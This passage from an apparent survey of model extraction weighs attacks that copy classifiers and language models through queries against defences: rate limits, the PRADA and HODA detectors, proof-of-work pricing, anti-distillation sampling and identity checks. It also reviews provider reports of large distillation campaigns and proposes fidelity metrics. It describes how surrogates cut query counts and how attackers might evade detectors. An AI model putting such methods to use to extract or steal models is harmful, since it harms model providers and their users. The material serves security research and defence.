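The surrogate improves the estimate almost fourfold with exact slopes but only twofold with signs. When the attacker knows only signs, the surrogate's direction gets no more weight than each random direction. Ma and colleagues address this with Prior-OPT, which uses a few more queries to estimate how good the surrogate's direction is and weights it accordingly. They report that it needed fewer queries than 11 other attacks.

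A similarity of 0.3 may be too high, since Suya and colleagues found values close to zero between their local and target models. Ma and colleagues also studied adversarial examples, and did not train their surrogates on the target's labels.

### Choosing queries with five surrogates

*Army of Thieves* tests the use of surrogates to choose queries for extraction itself, with targets that return only labels. The targets were ResNet-34 classifiers, and the attacker could make 30,000 queries from a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The attacker set aside 3,000 queries for validation and made the rest in ten rounds of 2,700, starting with a random batch. After each round, it trained five different pretrained networks on all the labels collected so far and used them to choose the next batch.

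The attack has two rules for selecting photographs. One averages the five networks' probabilities and picks the photographs with the highest entropy. The other counts each network's top answer as a vote and picks the photographs with the most disagreement among the votes. The table shows fidelity in percent. The single surrogates apparently have the same architecture as the target.

| Surrogate and selection rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects | Birds |
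|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, random | 76.88 | 42.78 | 61.17 | 36.90 |
| One network, uncertainty | 75.26 | 40.80 | 56.28 | 32.05 |
| Five networks, average uncertainty | 82.97 | 49.90 | 64.92 | 41.68 |
| Five networks, votes | 83.82 | 47.95 | 66.10 | 36.46 |
| Five networks, average uncertainty and K-center | 82.64 | 50.44 | 69.65 | 50.17 |

A single surrogate that chose the photographs it was least certain about did worse than random selection on all four tasks. The entropy calculation predicts the opposite, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong here. The surrogate may be badly calibrated, or the photographs it is uncertain about may reveal little about the kind of image the target classifies.

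The five networks did much better, but most of the improvement probably didn't come from their choice of queries. The ResNet-34 among them was trained on the same selected photographs, and its best fidelity on the four tasks was 75.33%, 44.36%, 61.93% and 39.16%, between 1.6 points worse and 2.3 points better than random selection. The rest of the gain seems to come from combining five networks, some of them stronger than ResNet-34. One of them, EfficientNet, reached 87.12% on CIFAR-10 alone, more than the whole group. Training the same five networks on random photographs would have separated the effect of the queries from the effect of the networks.

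The last row gives better evidence that the choice of queries matters. Adding the K-center rule, which favours varied queries, to average uncertainty raised fidelity by 8.5 points on birds and 4.7 on everyday objects, with the same five networks. It made almost no difference on the two CIFAR tasks. Both tasks that improved have at least 200 classes, so variety may help by finding examples of classes that average uncertainty missed, though the paper did not test this.

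*Army of Thieves* also uses the surrogates to save queries. After the query budget runs out, the surrogates label more photographs themselves, and the attack keeps only those on which all five agree with at least 90% confidence. If the surrogates were calibrated, the target's labels for these photographs would add little information, so guessing them should be safe. With average uncertainty, this raised fidelity by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 1.9 points on everyday objects. The researchers attribute the drop to too many photographs from a few classes about which the surrogates were already confident.

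Other label-only attacks also change several things at once. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes AugSteal, which combines filtering, active selection and artificially mixed images. A gain from the whole attack would not show how much the surrogate's guidance contributed.

### One extraction, many records

A finished surrogate can also save queries on a different task. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) used one for *membership inference*, working out whether a particular record was in the target's training data. With labels alone, an attacker can measure how far a record must change before the target's label changes, and compare that distance with a threshold. An earlier attack of this kind needed about 10,000 queries per record.

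Oksuz and colleagues instead extracted a surrogate once and tested every record on it, with no further queries to the target. The attacker started with about a tenth as many real records as the target had trained on, and created variations of them. In each round, the attacker selected a diverse set of variations for which the current surrogate's predictions were uncertain and which were close to earlier inputs where the surrogate matched the target poorly. The attacker then queried the target with these variations and retrained the surrogate on all the answers.

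The table shows the results in percent. The last column is the accuracy of membership inference on the target itself.

| Records | Queries | Surrogate's fidelity | Membership accuracy, surrogate | Membership accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited | 1,000 | 47.4 | 59.7 | 88.7 |
| Places visited | 10,000 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 88.7 |
| Places visited | 100,000 | 91.3 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Purchases | 10,000 | 59.2 | 56.3 | 84.9 |
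| Purchases | 100,000 | 72.7 | 68.0 | 84.9 |
| Purchases | 1,000,000 | 96.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| Hospital stays | 10,000 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 81.0 |
| Hospital stays | 100,000 | 78.0 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| Hospital stays | 1,000,000 | 88.6 | 76.6 | 81.0 |

The early surrogates were almost useless for membership inference. After 10,000 queries about hospital stays, it was little better than chance. Surrogates built with the largest query budgets were as informative as the target, or nearly so.

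If testing one record directly on the target takes 10,000 queries, extracting a surrogate takes as many queries as testing 10 records for places visited, or 100 for the other two datasets. Testing all 10,000 training records in the purchase data would take 100 million queries directly, but only 1 million with the surrogate. An attacker interested in only five people would need fewer queries to test them directly on the target.

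These targets were unusually easy to attack. They were small networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but were only 54% to 66% accurate on new records, and such overfitting makes membership easier to detect. The surrogates were the same kind of small network. The experiment has no second query set and no comparison with random queries, so it does not show that an early surrogate reduced the number of queries needed for later extraction.

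A finished surrogate can be more valuable when the target returns only labels, because attacking the target directly then takes more queries. An attacker who sees scores can sometimes judge membership from a single query, because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. If that worked as well as the surrogate, a surrogate that took 1 million queries to build would make up for them only after 1 million records, instead of after 100 with labels alone. Scores would also reduce the number of queries needed for extraction, but extraction would have to take 10,000 times fewer queries for the surrogate to break even at 100 records again.

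## Do rate limits and access restrictions stop an attacker who keeps what was learned?

A daily cap on queries only delays an attacker who keeps every answer, unless the provider replaces the target model before the attacker finishes. A cap on total queries limits what the surrogate can learn, but some attackers need so few queries that a cap low enough to stop them would also shut out ordinary customers. Both kinds of cap work only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

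### Caps per day and caps in total

Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 answers. A limit of 10,000 total queries per customer would keep the attacker to a fifth of them, but a limit of 1,000 queries per day would let the attacker collect all 50,000 in 50 days.

The daily cap is more effective if the provider replaces the target every 30 days. By day 50, the attacker has the full 50,000 answers, but 30,000 are from the old version and 20,000 are from the new one.

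An attacker with k accounts, each limited to r queries a day, needs N / (k·r) days to collect N answers. If each version of the model lasts D days, the attacker gets at most k·r·D answers from that version. The table assumes a cap of 1,000 queries a day per account.

| Accounts | Days to collect 50,000 answers | Most answers from one 30-day version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 60,000 |
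| 50 | 1 | 1,500,000 |

With a second account, the attacker finishes five days before the replacement.

Even with one account, the old answers are still partly useful after the target model is updated. If the new version gives the same label as the old one on 83.2% of inputs, as Amazon's film review service did after its large update, about 5,000 of the 30,000 old answers are out of date, or a tenth of the final 50,000. An attacker who wants a capable model rather than a faithful copy of one version may not care that the target has changed.

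Reusing a surrogate could also help the attacker finish before the deadline. To finish in 30 days with one account, the attacker would have to cut the number of queries by 40%, from 50,000 to 30,000. Choosing queries with an earlier surrogate might achieve that reduction on some tasks, but on CIFAR-10 the best selection rule that Pal and colleagues tested did only slightly better than random selection.

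### Extraction with very few queries

A low cap on total queries seriously hinders attackers who have no suitable data. According to *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, data-free attacks on small image classifiers take between 2 million and 20 million queries. Attackers who have data for the target's task can succeed with fewer than 10,000, sometimes far fewer.

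In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) copied target models under limits of 5 to 500 queries. Like GraphCLIP, a graph neural network classifies linked items, such as research papers that cite each other. Its encoder turns each item into an embedding, and a small head turns the embedding into a class.

The attack obtains the encoder without sending any queries. If the items to classify are already in the attacker's graph, the attacker trains the encoder on that graph without labels. If the surrogate must handle new items, the attacker leaves the encoder's weights random. An untrained encoder can still work because it mixes each item's features with those of its neighbours, so similar items tend to get similar embeddings.

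The attacker then groups the embeddings into one cluster per available query and queries the target with the item nearest each cluster's centre. The attacker trains only the head on the target's answers, which are hard labels.

The table shows accuracy in percent with 10 queries on three graphs of research papers.

| Graph | Target | Whole network trained on the answers | Encoder trained without queries, random queries | Encoder trained without queries, selected queries |
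|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 | 39.1 | 52.7 | 57.7 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 37.8 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Pubmed | 80.0 | 57.1 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

The encoder accounts for most of the improvement, adding 12 to 26 points. Selecting the queries added another 1 to 5 points, some of which may be due to chance because each figure comes from only three runs.

With 100 queries on graphs containing new items, fidelity ranged from 73.6% on a graph of Wikipedia articles to 92.7% on a graph of physics researchers. Podhajski and colleagues write that the best earlier attack needs about 5,000 queries to reach similar accuracy on the physics graph. Their own comparison suggests the gap is smaller. With 100 queries on that graph, an earlier attack reached 90.6% accuracy and theirs reached 91.2%, although the earlier attack received embeddings as well as labels.

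The attacker chooses all the queries in one pass, using an encoder that was not trained on the target's answers, so none of this involves surrogate reuse. The results depend instead on the attacker's data, which came from the same dataset as the target's training data. A provider can't take that data away by limiting queries.

### Examining a customer's history

A provider can look for patterns in queries instead of counting them. Spreading an attack over 50 days doesn't hide it from this kind of check, just as it doesn't hide it from Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor.

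The detector in *PRADA* measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query by the same customer that received the same label. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers. Attacks that create inputs by altering old ones in fixed steps produce many nearly identical distances. After 100 queries, the detector starts calculating the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when the distances fit a bell curve less well. It raises an alarm when the statistic falls below a threshold.

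On a digit classifier, the detector caught Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, 100 of which were the attacker's real starting images. It caught an attack by Tramèr and colleagues only after 5,560 queries. It raised no false alarms in either case.

Attacks were harder to detect on traffic signs. A threshold low enough to avoid false alarms missed one of four attacks. A higher threshold caught all four but raised false alarms in 0.1% of batches of 50 honest queries. If false alarms were independent, 11% of honest customers who sent 6,000 queries (120 batches) would trigger at least one. The 0.1% excludes simulated cars that sent a series of photographs of each sign as they approached it, which set off many false alarms because the photographs in each series are so similar.

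The detector also often misses attackers who send real photographs. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 queries from each simulated attacker. It caught at least 94% of those who sent synthetic images, but under 5% of those who sent photographs from other collections.

Their own detector measures how hard each query is for the target. The provider saves several snapshots of the target during training and runs every query through all of them. A typical photograph of a cat is labelled "cat" from the first snapshot onwards, while an unusual image may be labelled "dog", "fox" and "frog" before its label settles. The detector counts how many of a customer's queries settle at each snapshot and compares these counts with those for normal images. The distance between the two sets of counts is one minus their correlation, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

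The counts below are invented, for 100 queries and five snapshots.

| Label settles at snapshot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 60 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 7 | |
| Honest customer | 55 | 18 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 0.003 |
| Attacker | 5 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 1.90 |

In the real test with five snapshots on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.044. With eleven snapshots, the detector caught every simulated attacker after 100 queries and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of honest customers. With five snapshots, it caught about 94% of the simulated attackers who sent photographs from other collections after 100 queries, and over 99% of them after 200.

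Even a false positive rate of 0.02% matters on a large service. Suppose a million customers include 100 attackers. The detector would flag all 100 attackers and about 200 honest customers, so two out of three flagged customers would be honest. The provider also has to run 5 or 11 models for every query. It stores only a few numbers per customer, while *PRADA* keeps some of the queries themselves.

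The low error rate rests on a generous assumption, because Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated honest customers mainly with the target's own test images. A real customer with older cameras or rarer subjects could look like an attacker. Podhajski and colleagues assume an attacker whose images come from the target's own distribution, which makes the attacker look like a customer. That attacker might also finish before sending the 100 queries that either detector normally needs. Nobody seems to have tested Podhajski's attack against Sadeghzadeh's detection method.

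An attacker who knows how a detector works has a better chance of escaping it, but needs more queries to do so. Juuti and colleagues estimate that escaping their detector would take at least 3 to 10 additional queries for every useful one. In one case, an attack would grow from 1,600 queries to almost 16,000. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, that would take 16 days instead of two, so a detector can make a daily cap more effective even when it fails to catch anyone.

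An alarm also does not protect the answers the attacker has already collected. If the provider closes the account after 5,560 queries, the attacker can still train a surrogate on all 5,560 answers.

### Charging more for informative queries

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* proposes making customers solve a puzzle before they can read each answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer has to try different endings until the hash of the whole string (a kind of digital fingerprint) begins with a given number of zero bits. Getting k zero bits takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional bit doubles the work. The server can check a solution in one step.

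The puzzles get harder for customers who appear to have learned more than usual. To estimate this, the provider trains a group of models on its own data and lets them vote on each query. If they nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about the training data. If the vote is close, it reveals more. The calculation uses the chance that random noise added to the votes would change the winner:

½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

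Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for another class, and σ is the amount of noise. The sum runs over all the other classes, and erfc, the complementary error function, falls quickly towards zero as the lead grows. With 100 models, two classes and σ = 10, a vote of 95 to 5 gives a probability of about one in ten billion, while a vote of 55 to 45 gives 24%. The provider adds up the privacy loss from each customer's queries and uses the total to set the difficulty of the next puzzle.

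In the researchers' tests, this cost rose up to seven times as fast for attackers as for ordinary customers. The defence made attackers do up to 100 times as much computing, and ordinary customers less than twice as much.

This defence should be hardest on attackers who use an earlier surrogate well. A surrogate helps by finding inputs near the target's decision boundary, and the provider's models are likely to disagree on those inputs. Using the surrogate would then reduce the number of queries but make each one more burdensome.

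Whether the extra work deters an attacker depends on how much computing power the attacker has. If a query normally takes one second, 50,000 queries take 14 hours. If each query requires 100 times the work, they take 58 days on one computer, or one day on 58 computers. That may be prohibitive for a student, but a company that trains AI models would have little trouble supplying the computers.

The method must identify customers because the cost accumulates separately for each. Its baseline is a customer who sends ordinary inputs in random order. A hospital with many difficult cases would therefore pay more than one with easy cases, and an attacker who matched the baseline should pay about the same as an honest customer.

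### Making extra accounts less useful

The defences so far treat each account separately. Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), a method from Diao and colleagues, aims to reduce what an attacker can learn by combining several accounts. It uses the randomness in how language and image models generate outputs.

The provider sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts each account's queries in each group. It then sets the random numbers for an answer using only the group and the count. Suppose one customer asks for "a function that sorts a list" and another for "code to put a list in order". If this is each customer's first query in that group, the model uses the same random numbers for both, and the answers are likely to be similar. If the first customer asks again, the count is two and the model uses new random numbers.

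A customer with one account notices no difference, because each answer still follows the model's usual probabilities and is independent of that customer's other answers. But an attacker who combines answers from many accounts gets many near-duplicates.

In the simplest case, where the model generates samples without a prompt, 50 accounts making 20,000 queries each would collect a million answers but only 20,000 different ones. The usual bound on the gap between a surrogate's error in training and its error on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples. With 20,000 different answers, the bound would be about seven times as large as with a million.

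When prompts differ, the guarantee is weaker and helps only if the attacker's queries fall into far fewer groups than the attacker has accounts. The researchers' image experiment had about 250 groups and 50 accounts, so the guarantee does not cover its results.

Diao and colleagues had a large target language model answer ten versions of each question, then trained smaller surrogates on the answers. To allow for mistakes in grouping, similar questions shared random numbers only 70% of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy on mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a programming test (HumanEval).

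| Test | Surrogate | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59 | 73.39 | 62.72 | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70 | 73.16 | 60.13 | 26% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54 | 28.18 | 22.47 | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20 | 32.66 | 27.57 | 19% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70 | 71.95 | 65.20 | 44% |

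(The paper's text gives larger losses for GSM8K, but they don't match these accuracies.) The surrogates kept more than half of their improvement in every case, so LADS slowed the attack considerably but didn't stop it.

The image results depended heavily on how well the method worked in practice. The researchers measured quality with FID, a score that is lower for better images. With perfect grouping and fully shared random numbers, the surrogate's FID rose from 8.50 to 29.8. With both settings at 0.7 instead of 1, it rose only to 9.20.

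LADS does nothing about a single account that keeps querying, so it is only useful with a daily cap. The cap is much stronger if extra accounts add little. LADS assumes that the attacker wants one skill, such as coding, because queries about many subjects spread over too many groups. An attacker who worked out how the provider groups queries could also weaken LADS. It can't protect a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, since there is no randomness to share.

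Some honest users would be worse off. Diao and colleagues point out that academic groups sometimes run large evaluations from many accounts and would receive less varied answers. They suggest that providers give such groups a separate way to use the model.

### What providers have reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly sought Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools.

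A cap on each account achieves little by itself if an attacker can use many accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a cap of 1,000 a day would allow within a day. At 1,000 exchanges a day, one account would have needed about 36 years to make MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax did not have to start over, because a company that wants training data can keep the old model's answers and add better ones from the new model. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot's queries became more targeted in a later phase. Moonshot may have used the answers it had already collected to choose new queries, but Anthropic does not say what prompted the change, and people could have made that decision without a surrogate.

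Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts. Its apparent aim was to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It attributes the extraction attempts it saw to unnamed private companies and researchers around the world.

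In the autumn, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged that six China-based companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had already accused. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

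In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data taken from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the safeguards as limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and, for persistent offenders, bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* puts the false positive rate at under 0.1%. If that is a share of honest requests, a service that receives 100 million of them a day could wrongly block up to 100,000.

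A 90% to 99% reduction in extraction would be a much greater obstacle than a simple daily cap. An attacker who previously needed 50 days would need 500 to 5,000, by which time the target would probably be obsolete. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and attackers keep the answers they collected before the change.

Attackers can also switch to another provider's model. IBTimes UK relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm the report.

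Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's October claims. China's government rejects the accusations. It has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

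The same article raises a charge of double standards, since American companies arguably trained their own models on pirated books and articles copied from the web. It also cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. These points weaken the moral case behind the accusations but don't show that the accusations are false. The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic sells a competing product, and it argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

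### How good were the copies?

This can't be determined from the companies' reports, which give numbers of queries, accounts and tokens but not the accuracy or fidelity of any surrogate. Measuring how much 13 million exchanges improved MiniMax's model would require comparing it with one trained in the same way without them, which only MiniMax could easily do.

The quality of the finished models is weak evidence of how much extraction contributed to them. The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the most capable openly available model for cyber operations, and that Anthropic accuses the company of extracting such skills from American models. But Z.AI also has its own data, researchers and training methods, and no published work separates their contribution from Claude's. Similar outputs don't prove extraction either, because models trained on much the same public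 text can resemble each other without copying.

The number of exchanges may also be misleading because not all of them produced answers to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade responses for reinforcement learning. A model trained that way could improve without becoming much like Claude, so a test of fidelity might not detect the benefit.

### Identity checks, regional limits and limited release

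If each person or company can have only one account, a cap per account is also a cap per attacker, and detectors can examine the attacker's whole query history instead of a fragment. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the three US agencies recommend stronger identity checks partly for this reason.

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says attackers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Students, independent researchers and new companies use the same routes. They often have the least money and paperwork to prove who they are, so the checks will be much harder for them than for a large company with a legal department.

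Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. That rule excludes many people and businesses that have nothing to do with copying models, and it did not prevent the campaigns Anthropic described in February. The rule may have made those campaigns slower or more expensive, but this can't be measured because there is no comparable period without the rule.

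Limited release goes further by giving only vetted customers access to a model. With a few hundred known customers, a provider can examine each one's queries closely and has little reason to worry about false accounts. But outside researchers would need the provider's permission to test its safety claims, and faults that only a wide range of users would discover could go unnoticed for longer.

Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise sending suspected attackers to a weaker model without telling them. If a provider wrongly suspects a researcher, the researcher could unknowingly publish results from the weaker model as an evaluation of the stronger one.

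## How should extraction risk be measured?

A good measure of extraction risk compares the surrogate with the model the attacker could have built without the target's answers, and counts all the resources the attacker used to get those answers. Published results usually give only an accuracy or fidelity figure and a query count, both of which can be misleading.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose two unrelated models each correctly classify 90% of emails as spam or not spam. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of emails (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). With only two classes, the models give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 82% of emails. A surrogate with 90% accuracy and 82% fidelity to the target may therefore have learned nothing specific to it.

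For a target with accuracy a, a surrogate with accuracy b and c classes, the agreement to expect by chance is

E = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (c − 1)

This assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the other classes. With ten classes and two models that are each 90% accurate, E is still 81.1%, because nearly all the agreement comes from inputs that both models get right.

If F is the measured fidelity, (F − E) / (1 − E) is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the surrogate achieved. In the spam example, a fidelity of 91% is halfway between chance and a perfect match.

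Uneven classes raise chance agreement further. If the target marks 2% of emails as spam, a surrogate that marks none has 98% fidelity, so researchers should also report fidelity for each class.

The formula gives too low a baseline for most real models, because some inputs are hard for every model and unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. A better baseline is how often the target agrees with a model trained without the target's answers. It also helps to know the highest fidelity an attacker could reach. On images of clothing, for example, Jagielski and colleagues' best-equipped attacker reached only 93.4%, so 93% would be an excellent result for that task.

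The precision of a fidelity measurement also depends on the size of the test set. A measured fidelity of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points either way with 1,000 test inputs, and 0.6 points with 10,000. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

### Why accurate targets look easier to copy

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained 180 surrogates against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. The targets were SimpleNet, a small network, and two ResNet-34s, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the results when the surrogate had the target's architecture and 45,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. All figures are percentages, and the chance column applies the formula above to their results.

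| Target | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity | Chance agreement | Target's correct answers matched | Target's mistakes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76 | 90.27 | 90.61 | 82.9 | 94.83 | 43.57 |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61 | 96.67 | 93.50 | 90.5 | 98.44 | 21.13 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14 | 96.49 | 96.84 | 93.7 | 98.18 | 51.40 |

The last two columns are calculated from *joint accuracy*, the share of inputs that both models classify correctly. For SimpleNet, joint accuracy was 87.02% and the target's accuracy was 91.76%, so the surrogate matched 94.83% of the target's correct answers (87.02 / 91.76). The two models agreed on 90.61% of inputs, so they gave the same wrong answer on 3.59% (90.61 − 87.02). The target was wrong on 8.24% of inputs, so the surrogate matched 43.57% of the target's mistakes (3.59 / 8.24).

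Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. Surrogates learn a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so a target that makes few mistakes is easier to match.

This tendency has exceptions. A ResNet-34 surrogate of SimpleNet reached 91.95% fidelity, slightly higher than SimpleNet's accuracy. A SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch had its lowest fidelity, 90.33%, on the most accurate target, compared with 90.61% and 91.41% on the other two. The researchers suggest that an attacker does better by training the surrogate the way the provider trained the target.

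Chance agreement also accounts for much of the rise in fidelity down the table. Fidelity was 7.7 points above chance for SimpleNet but only about 3 points above chance for each ResNet-34. If a provider improves its model, the measured fidelity of surrogates could therefore rise even though attackers have learned no more about what makes that model distinctive.

The attacker's images may be one reason that surrogates learn so few mistakes. They came from CIFAR-10, which the targets had also trained on. A network usually gets nearly all of its own training images right, so the targets' answers probably contained few mistakes to learn from. A ResNet-18 surrogate of SimpleNet trained on these images reached 91.7% fidelity but matched only 23% of the target's mistakes. Another ResNet-18, trained on CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same ten classes, reached 87.8% fidelity but matched 43% of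 the mistakes. The second surrogate was also less accurate, so it may have matched more mistakes simply because it was wrong more often on difficult images. Either way, an attacker who wants to find inputs that fool the target might prefer the surrogate with the lower fidelity.

Attackers can easily misjudge how well their extraction worked. The researchers compared the attacker's estimate of fidelity, based on held-out images of the kind it had queried, with fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images. These results are for ResNet-18 surrogates of the pretrained target after 45,000 queries.

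| Attacker's images | Attacker's estimate | Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 83.48% | 91.76% |
| Made by an image generator | 97.50% | 74.00% |

The generated images were too easy to be a good test of the copy. An attacker who relied on them would think the copy almost perfect, even though it disagreed with the target on a quarter of real photographs.

### The same data, labelled by other means

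An attacker with good data might get an equally good model by paying people to label it instead of querying the target. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* tested this by giving the attacker a share of the target's training data and training surrogates on the same inputs with three kinds of label: the target's full scores, its hard labels, and the original human labels. The tasks were CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

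The three surrogates were almost equally accurate at every amount of data. They also learned at about the same speed, so the target's answers did not even save training time. The researchers conclude that the target served merely as a source of labels. The amount of data made a much bigger difference:

| Share of the target's training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
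| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

They then let the attacker add queries on other kinds of input. The extra queries greatly helped an attacker with 1% of the training data, but an attacker with half of the CIFAR-10 data gained at most 1.4%.

Their explanation is that unrelated inputs help only if the target's behaviour on them reveals something about its behaviour on the inputs that matter. If the boundary between two classes is known to be a straight line, two queries are enough to locate it, wherever they fall. If the boundary is straight in the region customers use but bends several times outside it, an attacker who doesn't know the region's location needs at least ten queries to trace the whole boundary.

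To test this on real models, the researchers built targets that returned plausible but false answers when their confidence was low, which mostly affected unrelated inputs. Attackers with little suitable data did much worse against these targets, and some got less accurate surrogates than if they had made no extra queries. The effect was weaker for some text queries, which were more like the target's own data.

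One weakness of the comparison of labels is that the attacker's inputs came from the target's own training set, where the target's labels were probably almost identical to the human ones. Two surrogates trained on nearly the same labels will perform alike whatever the target has learned. New images of the same kind would be a fairer test, because the target would make more mistakes on them. The experiment also measured only accuracy. Human labels contain no information about the target's particular mistakes, so the target's answers might still matter to an attacker who wants fidelity.

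Every extraction study would benefit from comparing the surrogate, on both measures, with a model trained on the same inputs with human labels. Suppose a surrogate trained on 10,000 of the target's labels has 90% fidelity, and the model trained on human labels has 88%. The target's answers then added only 2 points, and the attacker could have reached 88% without querying the target. The same comparison would show how many of the shared mistakes in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiment came from the target and how many any model would have made.

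*Beyond Labeling Oracles* also compares the cost of querying a model with the cost of labelling data. At Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images costs $2,400. An attack that sends 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who needs 3,000 labels could pay up to 80 cents for each without exceeding $2,400.

The 80-cent figure overstates what an attacker should pay per label, because it compares labelling 3,000 images with labelling 60,000. People would label the same 3,000 images for $120, so an attacker who needs only labels should pay the target no more than 4 cents each. The figure is also based on the surrogate being as good as the target, but even 10% of the training images gave a surrogate 16 points less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation changes where labels are expensive, as with medical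 data. In those cases, a cheap API could save an attacker a lot of money, though it would provide nothing beyond labels.

### Do faithful copies behave alike?

Two surrogates can have the same fidelity but disagree with the target on different inputs. Suppose a surrogate of a loan model disagrees with it on 40 of 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 96%. If all 40 belong to a minority group of 100 people, fidelity for that group is only 60%.

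Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied how much near-identical surrogates can differ. They copied models that worked on US census records, medical images and financial news. For each attack and dataset, they extracted one surrogate and made thousands of variants of it with dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's units. They call the variants that perform about as well as the original surrogate a *Rashomon set*, and use three measures to describe it:

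- **Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the original surrogate.
- **Discrepancy** is the share of inputs on which the most different variant disagrees with it.
- **Rashomon Capacity** measures how widely the variants' probabilities for an input are spread.

If three variants each disagree with the original on a different one of ten inputs, ambiguity is 30% and discrepancy is 10%.

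The table shows results for four tasks. The ranges cover two extraction attacks and several dropout rates, up to 3% for the census tasks and up to 10% for the X-rays.

| Task | Fidelity to the target | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | mostly above 85% | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| In employment | about 95% | 28–65% | 4–5% |
| Still at last year's address | above 94% | 40–100% | close to 0% |
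| Pneumonia on X-rays | about 96% | 30–74% | below 4.4% |

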